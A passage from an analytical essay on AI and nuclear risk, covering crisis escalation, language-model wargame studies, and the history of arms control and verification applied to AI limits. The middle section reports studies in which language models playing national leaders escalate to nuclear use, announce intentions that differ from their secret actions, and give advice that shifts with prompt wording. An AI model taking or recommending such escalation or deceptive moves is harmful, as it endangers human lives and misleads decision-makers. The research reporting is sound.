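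The Soviet Union came much closer to automating a launch. Its Perimeter system, often called the "dead hand", entered service in 1985 so that the country could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet leaders would activate the system in a crisis. It would then monitor sensors for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether the links to the military leadership still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, a few officers in a deep bunker would receive the authority to launch. They would fire command rockets, which would fly across the country sending launch orders to the remaining missiles. The Soviet Union considered and rejected a version without the officers.

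Perimeter could make a false alarm less dangerous. A leader who was unsure about a warning could wait, because retaliation would follow even if the leader died. But the system also shows why attacks on command networks are so risky, since a cyberattack that cut off the military leadership would meet one of Perimeter's conditions for retaliation. The sensors would still have to detect explosions.

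An intruder who enters a command network to spy looks much like one preparing to shut it down. Frontier models make such intrusions easier because they are skilled at hacking. Some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an attack meant to disrupt a conventional campaign could look like the start of a nuclear one. Rendall and colleagues add that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already broken into its systems, so both sides could expect to win.

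### When a drone disappears

Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019. Trump approved strikes in response and then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In wargames that Erik Lin-Greenberg published in 2022, players also responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft.

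Autonomy makes such incidents harder to interpret. If an American robotic vessel turned into Chinese waters, Beijing could not easily tell whether the cause was an order, a software failure or a third party taking control. The American operators might not know either if they had lost contact. Governments may also send drones closer to a rival's coast than they would send a crew, and the rival may be more willing to shoot them down. If drones halved the chance that each incident would escalate but tripled the number of incidents, the expected number of escalations would rise by half.

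### Language models as leaders

Researchers have mostly studied AI advice in a crisis by having language models play the leaders. In an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of one model ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, running each one ten times per scenario. The three scenarios began with an invasion, a cyberattack and no conflict.

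GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat did so in about 0.1% to 0.2% of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm did so in about 7%. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." All five models built up their armed forces even when the game began peacefully, and some escalated suddenly in ways the researchers could not predict.

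Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash in a harsher game. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played each rival six times and itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

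The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The player who chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5% to 15% risk of an "accident" that made them one to three steps more extreme. The opponent saw the result but did not know it was accidental. Accidents occurred in 86% of games. The rules imposed them at random, although Jacobs presents them as the models going beyond their own reasoning.

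Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. That figure may be too high, because it counts every action at or above "limited nuclear use" on the scale, and two of the higher steps are only threats of a larger strike. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents twice escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme choices to it. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent reduce its escalation only 25% of the time.

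Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 far more willing to use nuclear weapons. In games without a deadline, it crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it crossed the threshold every time and won 75% of its games. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns, then ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but an accident escalated them into all-out war.

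A player that is losing on the last turn has little reason to hold back. Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma similarly depends on later rounds. But the games with deadlines also had more alarming stories. In one, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that failing to act meant certain destruction. Payne acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's.

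Small changes to a prompt, such as its language, can also affect whether a model recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear state whose opponent could not retaliate. The prompt told them to win and did not mention casualties. In a version where the state was already winning without a strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the English prompt also told it to write out its reasoning in English, the rate rose to 93%; when told to reason in Japanese instead, it recommended a strike in 37% of runs. Five of the nine models recommended a strike in most runs regardless of the language.

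The largest study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found much lower rates of nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers from eight models on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, with real countries in the leading role. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers but threatened it in 8% to 22%. The models chose to use or threaten nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, a difference that may partly reflect the two countries' actual policies. When asked the same crisis question five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases.

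Payne's 95% is a share of games, while Jensen and colleagues' 2% is a share of answers, so the two figures conflict less than they appear to. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players making decisions on each turn. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. The rest of the difference could come from Payne's rules, which rewarded escalation, or from the different models the two studies tested.

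### From a game to a government

These experiments do not show how people would act in a crisis. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that a wargame between language models provides data about language models. The design of the game can also determine the result. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a model used to judge the moves can also add escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The AI players at first avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations.

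*Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 214 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate similar teams. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to what the models did. A general who used such a model to predict how a particular Chinese leader would react could therefore be badly misled.

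For governments that use AI as an adviser, the most useful finding is that the advice changes easily. An officer who types that a decision is due in 15 minutes might get a more aggressive recommendation than a colleague who leaves that out, and neither would know unless they compared answers. Asking the same question several times in different words would reveal some of this instability with little effort. Giving officials the same simulated crisis with and without AI advice would also help, because none of these studies measured how much the advice affects people's decisions.

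### Could AI find the hidden missiles?

Nuclear deterrence depends on some weapons surviving an attack, which is why states put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. Some analysts fear that AI could find these submarines and launchers by combining satellite images, radio signals and data from underwater sensors. Others fear it could make missile defence good enough to intercept the missiles that survived an attack. A state with either ability might be tempted to strike first because it expected little or no retaliation.

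James Fearon, who also set out the commitment problem, argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. States can use decoys, jam sensors and move their launchers more often, and AI can help them do it. A launcher can also move after it is found. Suppose a satellite spots one on a truck 20 minutes before a missile can reach it. At 60 kilometres an hour, the truck could end up anywhere within 20 kilometres. If one warhead destroys any launcher within four kilometres, covering that area would take at least 25 warheads. The attacker could use fewer if there were few roads, or if it could track the truck and redirect the missile in flight.

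An attacker would also have to destroy almost every launcher. If it had a 97% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, it would have less than a 5% chance of destroying them all.

Missile defence makes a first strike look more attractive because the defence then only has to stop the warheads that survive the strike. The Pentagon thinks China has roughly 600 warheads. A defence that stops 90% of them would let 60 through in a full attack. If a first strike had already destroyed 90% of the warheads, the same defence would let through only six. These are generous assumptions, and six warheads could still kill millions of people. But the calculation helps to explain why China is concerned about Golden Dome, the missile defence project that Trump announced in 2025. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) says the project threatens to fuel a new arms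 race.

Fearon's argument is a convincing reason not to attempt a first strike, but it may not reassure a government that fears one. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear could make states quick to act in a crisis. A government that doubts its missiles will survive may plan to launch them as soon as it receives a warning, or let local commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital. Either policy would make an alarm like the one in 1983 far more dangerous. The fear is also hard to disprove, because a rival can count interceptors but cannot see whether a software update has made a sensor better at finding submarines.

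### Attacking before a rival pulls ahead

A state could also start a war to stop its rival from gaining a decisive lead in AI, which would be the commitment problem in its most extreme form. China's leaders might attack if they thought the United States was within a year of being able to dominate them permanently, and American leaders could reason the same way about China. The attack might begin with hacking and extend to attacks on data centres or their power supplies. Some strategists want to use the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent.

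Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that either country would attack the other's AI programme. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear-armed state over something that looked harmless. Even if the attacker saw a 50% chance that the rival's lead would be decisive and a 40% chance that an attack would prevent it, the attack would have only a 20% chance of averting domination. The attacker would have to weigh that chance against the risk of a nuclear war.

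But governments have accepted such risks before. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles near its coast. They think an attack would be much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. Even leaders who would never bomb a data centre to stop a rival from building superintelligence might take greater risks in a Taiwan crisis if they thought the outcome would also decide the AI race.

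### Better information

AI could also help to calm a crisis. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that simulations could test theories of escalation across many scenarios, while people keep control of nuclear decisions. These tests would be valuable because there have been so few nuclear crises to learn from. During a real crisis, software could compare a rival's troop movements with its movements in earlier exercises and quickly show that a rumour of an attack was false. Its assessments might also be less distorted by anger or wishful thinking than those of a tired official.

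Payne's games give some support to this hope, because the models usually predicted their opponents' moves fairly well. But Claude, whose forecasts were the most accurate, took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakness just before GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Leaders most need a forecast when an opponent is about to change course, but that is also when forecasts based on past behaviour are least reliable.

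Better surveillance can also frighten the country being watched. If American satellites and software could confirm that China's mobile missiles were still in their bases, Washington would have less reason to fear an attack. But China would know that the same information could guide an American first strike, and it might move the missiles out and hide them.

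## When have rivals agreed to limit weapons, and why is it rare?

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that enemies can have a common interest in limiting their weapons. Neither Washington nor Moscow wanted a nuclear war that started by mistake, and both would have liked to spend less on preparing for one, even if they didn't trust each other. But each also wanted the terms that suited it best, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits Schelling with identifying the tension between seeking those terms and the shared benefit. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds that policymakers have often pursued disarmament, stability and an advantage over the other side in the same negotiation.

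### How much to show a rival

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the fear that the openness needed to reveal cheating could also show a rival where to attack. The same fear might lead China to hide its missiles from American satellites.

In one model, a state can secretly try to build a weapon, and its rival offers it a reward for not trying. The state loses the reward if the rival detects the attempt. It also loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because the rival then learns of the new weapon.

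Suppose an attempt uses 2 points and has a 10% chance of success in each round. Success is worth 100 points, and the reward is worth 20. The expected gain from trying is 8 points, which is 10% of 100, less the 2 points used. The reward is lost if the attempt succeeds or if the rival detects a failed attempt. If the rival detects failed attempts with probability *d*, the expected loss is 20 × (0.1 + 0.9*d*). This equals 8 when *d* is one third, so the rival has to catch at least one in three failed attempts for the agreement to hold.

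Two states need no inspections if spies and satellites can detect cheating often enough to deter it. Otherwise, a state has to let its rival look more closely, and inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Suppose deterring cheating requires at least a one-in-three chance of detection, but above 50% the rival learns so much that it would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. Any level between a third and a half will then work. But if the rival learns that much when the chance of detection is only 20%, no level will work, and the two states will miss an agreement that both wanted.

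The faster a weapons programme advances, the more closely a rival has to monitor it. If the chance of success in each round doubles from 10% to 20% and nothing else changes, the rival has to detect seven of every eight failed attempts.

The model also implies that states could agree to limit even a decisive weapon if inspections revealed cheating and nothing else. A cheater would gain no head start, because its rival would notice at once and respond as quickly as it would have without an agreement. With AI, the rival might not be able to respond as quickly, since a country that had shut down part of its programme would need time to restart it.

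### Iraq, the interwar fleets and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three very different periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors wanted to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to gain access to the Special Security Office, which had concealed Iraq's weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Captured recordings show Saddam and his officials discussing the danger. American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons, though Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

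Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that the 2003 war would not have happened without this problem. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, entered palaces and found no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but the United States invaded four months later.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so the British Admiralty was confident it would hear of any new one without inspections. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Close inspection had worked in Germany after 1919, but Britain refused it at home. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

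The Cold War provides better evidence because some of its negotiations resemble each other. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but a similar agreement, SALT I, succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos. Talks on medium-range missiles stalled in the early 1980s, when the United States wanted inspections anywhere at any time. They succeeded in 1987 with narrower inspections that protected more secrets.

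Politics had also changed by 1987. Soviet leaders had decided that their generals resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders may have feared inspections less partly because they already wanted the treaty and so found its risks easier to accept. Vaynman's later book gives domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, it argues that the uncertainty created by a new leader or social unrest can make agreements possible.

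### Seven limits compared

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to limit weapons from the medieval crossbow to cluster bombs. It counts an agreement as successful if it restrained what states did, even for a time. Five of the seven limits in this table meet that standard at least partly.

| Limit | Military value | How states checked | What happened |
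|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships (Washington Naval Treaty, 1922) | Very high | Spies and press reports | Held for 14 years, then lapsed after Japan gave notice |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships (London rules, 1930 and 1936) | High | Sinkings were hard to hide | Broke down within weeks of war in 1939 |
| Bombing of civilians (promises to President Roosevelt, 1939) | Much lower than air forces expected | Damage was visible | Germany bombed Poland at once; Britain and Germany abandoned restraint in 1940 |
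| Poison gas (Geneva Protocol, 1925) | Modest against troops with masks | No inspections, but use was hard to hide | Mostly held in the Second World War; a 1993 treaty also banned possession |
| Biological weapons (convention of 1972) | Uncertain | No inspections | Still in force, despite a large Soviet violation |
| Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km (INF Treaty, 1987) | High | Satellites, inspections and factory sensors | Destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles; the United States left in 2019 over Russian violations |
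| Long-range nuclear forces (START, 1991, and New START, 2010) | Very high | Satellites, shared data and inspections | START expired in 2009 and New START in February 2026 |

The Washington treaty allowed Japan three tons of large warships for every five that Britain or the United States were allowed. France and Italy got 1.75 each. The powers wanted to avoid an expensive race that would leave nobody safer, but they could still compete in cruisers until a second treaty limited those in 1930. Japan resented its smaller share and eventually refused to renew the limits.

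The two clear failures were rules that limited how states used weapons they kept. A submarine was supposed to warn a merchant ship and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. To do this, the submarine had to surface, and the merchant ship could then ram it or radio its position to a warship. The submarine also had no room for survivors. On the day Britain entered the war in 1939, Germany ordered its submarines to follow the rules, but it dropped much of the order within weeks. In 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

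Britain and Germany tried to spare each other's cities at first, partly because they feared retaliation. But factories and railways were in cities, and bombers often missed. On 24 August 1940 German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler then ordered his air force to attack London.

A complete ban was easier to keep. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, so at Ypres in 1915 Germany released chlorine from 5,730 canisters and argued that this was legal. The 1925 protocol closed this gap. In the Second World War the major powers all had gas but did not use it in battle against enemies that could retaliate with it. Schelling thought "no gas" worked because both sides could recognise the line without discussing it, while "some gas" would have raised endless questions about where and how much. Leaders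 could also keep gas locked away, so a lost bomber crew could not use it by accident.

The Biological Weapons Convention was just as simple, but the Soviet Union was building a new weapons programme when it signed and continued it into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. The convention had no inspectors. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Even inspectors might have missed the programme, because much of the work could pass for medical research, but they could have questioned amounts of anthrax too large for vaccine work.

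### Inspectors at the factory gate

To verify the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had to check for mobile missiles that satellites could easily miss. Each could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, a limit that fell to ten in the final years. American inspectors could also watch the gates of one Soviet missile factory, and Soviet inspectors one American plant, for up to 13 years.

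The Soviet factory still made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the treaty allowed but that was hard to tell from the banned SS-20. A sensor at the gate could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), inspectors also told the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, which worked because their warheads differed. Both governments accepted that these checks could not catch every violation and only had to make cheating on a useful scale too risky.

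The inspections ended in 2001, as planned, and the treaty lasted another 18 years. The United States formally accused Russia of violating it in 2014. Both countries also worried that China, which had never joined, could build these missiles without limit.

### The end of New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts that in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures. Each side then had to rely mainly on its own intelligence.

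New START expired in February 2026. The two sides reportedly had an informal understanding that neither would do anything drastic for six months while they talked (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Moscow says it offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if Washington did the same, but got no answer (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*).

Trump wants China in any new treaty. China has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and says the other two should make large cuts first. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that the three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no limits. Equal limits would either let China build up enormously or require the other two to cut their arsenals by almost 90%. Unequal limits would require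 China to accept a lower ceiling than its rivals, as Japan did in the 1922 naval treaty.

### Did states give up only what they didn't want?

Sceptics think agreements like these achieve little. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), drawing on Colin Gray's book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that hostile states will not limit weapons they consider critical to their goals. It adds that Washington tends to overlook violations to save the arms control process, so the United States stays bound after its opponent has stopped complying.

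The Soviet biological programme fits this view. The convention required little of the United States, which had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, and it failed to restrain the Soviet Union. Many successful bans also cover weapons with few uses, such as nuclear weapons on the seabed and bullets that leave glass in the body.

Rivals have sometimes given up weapons they valued. Battleships were the most prized weapons of their time, and the naval powers scrapped ships they had already built. The missiles that the INF Treaty destroyed were new and expensive, and both sides had deployed them because they thought they needed them. Each side still had plenty of other missiles, which probably made the treaty easier to sign, but that doesn't explain why both governments would spend years negotiating over weapons they didn't want.

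City bombing also challenges the sceptics, because it shows that low military value was not enough to sustain restraint without a clear line between permitted and forbidden attacks. Britain and Germany both wanted to avoid bombing cities, and the bombing did not break civilian morale as its advocates had promised, yet restraint collapsed.

The sceptics have a stronger case about how long agreements last. The naval limits ended when Japan wanted a larger fleet, and the INF Treaty ended after Russia decided it wanted a banned missile. States can limit weapons they value, but only while each prefers limits on both sides to no limits. That preference can survive considerable hostility. War on the Rocks points out that rivals have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

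### Applying the record to AI

According to Scharre and Lamberth, a limit is most likely to succeed when the weapon has little military value and people find it especially cruel or dangerous. It also helps if it is clear what is banned, armed forces can obey the rule, rivals can see violations, and few states have to agree. Legal form matters much less, since states have broken treaties in wartime and kept informal promises for decades.

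Autonomous weapons meet few of these conditions. Their military value is high, especially where the enemy can jam radio links. Public horror at the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill helps the case for a ban, though the wounds are no worse than those from other weapons. A ban on all autonomous weapons would be the simplest rule, but it would also cover ships' automatic missile defences. A rule that a person must approve every attack would be hard to obey in war, since a jammed drone would have to give up its mission. Violations would be nearly invisible, and a state could change the software after inspectors had left. Any agreement would also need the consent of dozens of states.

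Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting something visible instead. States that feared swarms of small drones hunting people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. That was more plausible in 2022 than it is now, because the war in Ukraine has since made small drones indispensable to many armies. Rules for how uncrewed ships behave near other vessels look more promising. Other crews can see whether a ship obeys, and such rules can be useful in peacetime even if they fail in war.

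A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons has much better prospects. A government gains little militarily from giving a machine that power if its leaders can expect to survive long enough to give the order themselves. The danger is obvious, and all sides share it. "No machine may launch" is about as clear a rule as "no gas", and leaders who control their nuclear forces tightly could obey it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and even an agreement between two or three of them would be worth having.

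A rule on software in nuclear command networks would be hard to check, because outsiders can't see the software. Inspections would be extremely dangerous, since they could show a rival how to disable the network. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement needs less checking when there is less to gain from cheating, and here there would be very little to gain, so the rule could work without inspectors. It would also change little, because it wouldn't cover software that only advises leaders, which is more valuable and much harder to define.

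Frontier AI has the highest potential value of the three, and much of that value is civilian. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of states that want to stop a costly military competition without giving up useful civilian technology. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have made armies easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the loss would have been far too great. Governments may see a broad limit on AI the same way. The essay *artificial intelligence arms control* predicts that great powers will consider cutting-edge AI essential to their economies and armed forces.

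The danger of frontier AI could outweigh its value if leaders believed they might lose control of it. Fear of retaliation held governments back from using gas, but a government that feared losing control of AI would have a reason to stop even if nobody could retaliate. It is hard to convince leaders of such a danger before a disaster, though. European governments had worried about gas before 1914 but still used it once they thought it might break the stalemate.

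A ban on "AI" would be too vague. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a promise in the 1890s not to use industrial technology in war. A limit on compute would be clearer, as the Washington treaty's limit on tonnage was, and companies could comply with it. The large data centres that train frontier models are also easier to find than software. But inspectors inside one might learn valuable commercial or military secrets, and Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is still no equivalent of the neutron measurement for showing what a model might do. The strongest point in favour of a limit is that two governments could restrain nearly all of the leading developers, though this advantage will shrink if advanced chips and models spread.

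### Exit clauses and the pace of AI

Most arms control treaties let a government leave. Finke finds that START was to last 15 years and New START ten, with one possible extension of up to five. Either side could withdraw sooner if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, with six months' notice under START and three under New START. The Washington treaty had no such early exit and bound its members until the end of 1936. A government that wanted to end it had to give two years' notice but did not have to give a reason.

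Countries can leave even long-term arms control treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defences, had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences against countries such as North Korea. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb three years later. The United States and several other members still don't recognise the withdrawal.

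Notice periods are useful when they are long compared with the time it takes to build the weapon. Six months' warning was reasonable for missiles, because neither superpower could change the balance much in that time. In AI, six months is nearly as long as the average American lead since 2023. The four months that Finke proposes would use up more than half of that lead.

Fixed limits also become outdated faster in AI. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds every year. After the five-year first period that Finke recommends, developers under an unchanged cap could build a model that would have needed 243 times as much compute at the start. The parties might have to lower the cap several times, rather than raise it in stages, to keep the most capable models from improving. A cap could also slow the search for better methods, since that search uses compute,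 but nobody knows by how much.

To keep bans from becoming outdated as technology changes, Scharre and Lamberth suggest banning a purpose instead of a technical feature. The 1995 ban on blinding lasers covers weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power or wavelength, so better lasers have not made it obsolete. With AI, inspectors often cannot see the purpose. Negotiators could instead set a numerical limit that inspectors can check and revise it every year, but each revision would give an unhappy government another chance to walk away. The first agreement could also come too late for a technology that changes this quickly. The INF Treaty took seven years to negotiate, while ChatGPT was released only about four years before Trump and Xi agreed to talk about AI.

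## Does arming first help to win an agreement?

If a treaty takes years to negotiate, a government may prefer to build first and bargain later from a stronger position. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to approach superintelligence this way. The argument is that a buildup gives a state something to trade and shows its rival that winning is impossible, so the rival will prefer limits on both sides to an open race.

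The prisoner's dilemma shows why arming first might help to win an agreement. A state that races alone gets 4 and has no reason to settle for the 3 that mutual restraint would bring. Once its rival races too, it gets only 2, and a deal becomes attractive. But a state that arms to draw level and then pulls ahead may come to prefer its lead to the deal it wanted.

A bargaining chip is a weapon or restriction that a state creates or keeps partly to trade away. It works only if the rival believes that the build-up can be reversed and that the offer to reverse it is sincere. The rival must also be able to respond before soldiers, factories and politicians come to depend on the new weapons.

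### The missiles of 1979

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach most West European capitals. On 12 December 1979 NATO decided to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe, 108 of them Pershing II ballistic missiles and the rest cruise missiles. It also offered to negotiate limits. In its communiqué, NATO (1979) called these "two parallel and complementary approaches". The missiles would not be ready until 1983, so Moscow had four years to make a deal before any arrived.

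Most of that time was wasted, according to a history by former American officials, *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012). Soviet leaders hoped that huge protests in Western Europe would stop the deployment. In 1981 President Ronald Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Some of his advisers seem to have liked it because they expected the Soviets to refuse. In 1982 the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise that allowed each side 75 launchers in Europe and ruled out Pershing IIs, but neither government backed it.

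In autumn 1983 Moscow offered to remove 572 warheads if NATO gave up its planned 572. NATO's missiles therefore had bargaining value before they were deployed, although the offer would have left the Soviet Union with some missiles and the United States with none. The first Pershing IIs reached West Germany that November, and the Soviet negotiators walked out.

Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. He dropped one Soviet demand after another, and in December 1987 he signed the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

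Bohlen and colleagues find it hard to believe that the talks would have gone this way without the American deployments. Soviet leaders feared that a Pershing II could destroy their command posts in Moscow with almost no warning. American specialists thought the missile lacked the range and accuracy to do this, but Gorbachev called it "a gun pressed to our temple", according to Savranskaya and Blanton in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*.

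But the Pershings were already in place in 1984, when there were no talks. The bigger change was in Moscow, where Gorbachev thought the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy and needed calmer relations with the West to carry out his reforms. Soviet military planners had also concluded years earlier that a nuclear war in Europe would kill most of their own advancing troops, which made the SS-20s less useful than they looked. Savranskaya and Blanton cite Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, who thought Reagan's belligerence had backfired by making Moscow less willing to compromise. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) gives much of the credit to Reagan's goodwill and eagerness to negotiate, which reassured Gorbachev.

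The Soviet leadership also used its missiles as a bargaining chip, tying any deal on them to limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a missile shield. At a Politburo meeting on 26 February 1987, Gorbachev at first said "We need SS-20s to delay the deployment of SDI". Yegor Ligachev answered that Soviet defences would be no weaker without the missiles, according to the minutes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. Gorbachev asked whether he could trade them for an agreement on Afghanistan, and Dobrynin told him that the Americans wanted neither. By the end of the meeting Gorbachev had decided to negotiate on the missiles separately, partly to win over Western opinion and get the Pershings removed.

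These minutes support a modest version of the case for arming first. The Pershings gave Gorbachev something to gain from an agreement and made very unequal cuts easier to defend to his generals. But the minutes are poor evidence that his predecessors would have given in to the same pressure.

SDI is evidence against arming first, because Reagan refused to trade it. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, written after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, he complained that the Soviets had refused progress in any area unless the United States killed the project. The missile deal became possible a few months later, partly because Soviet scientists had persuaded Gorbachev that SDI would not work. In this case, an agreement became easier when the Soviets stopped fearing the American programme.

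New weapons were also hard to give up by 1987. The United States wanted the treaty to cover the Oka, a Soviet missile that had only recently entered service. The Soviets had tested it to 400 kilometres, below the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. Gorbachev kept the chief of the general staff out of the room while he agreed to include it. The defence minister called the concession a "state crime", and Gorbachev replaced him only after an amateur West German pilot embarrassed the armed forces by landing a small plane beside Red Square.

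The strategy was also dangerous. Petrov's false alarm came eight weeks before the first Pershings reached Germany. For the next four years, a similar alarm could have left Soviet leaders even less time to check whether it was real.

### A missile defence and a missed chance

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a clearer example of a bargaining chip that worked. In 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of interceptors that would at first protect American missile bases. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, records that the full system could not have passed Congress "under any circumstances". A smaller version with four sites got most of its support as a bargaining chip. The treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two sites each, with 100 interceptors per site, and a companion agreement, SALT I, froze the number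 of missile launchers.

Washington had in effect traded away defences it probably could not have built. Soviet leaders could read about the opposition in Congress, but they could not be sure it would last if the talks failed. They also had their own reasons to want a limit, since interceptors were expensive and an attacker could overwhelm them fairly cheaply by adding warheads. Safeguard was easy to give up because hardly any of it existed. The United States finished only one site, in North Dakota, and closed it within months.

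The briefing notes also presented it as a success that the 1972 agreements did not restrict another American programme. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. Potter (1977) found that supporters had defended them in turn as a cheap way to cover more Soviet targets, a hedge against Soviet missile defences and a bargaining chip. A weapon with that many uses is a poor bargaining chip because somebody will always have a reason to keep it.

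In 1970 each side proposed a MIRV ban that suited itself. The Americans had already tested MIRVs, so they proposed banning tests and deployment, which would have preserved their lead. Their proposal also included inspections that they knew Moscow disliked. The Soviets had not tested any, and proposed banning production and deployment but allowing tests, which would have let them catch up. They agreed on neither proposal, and the United States began deploying MIRVs that year.

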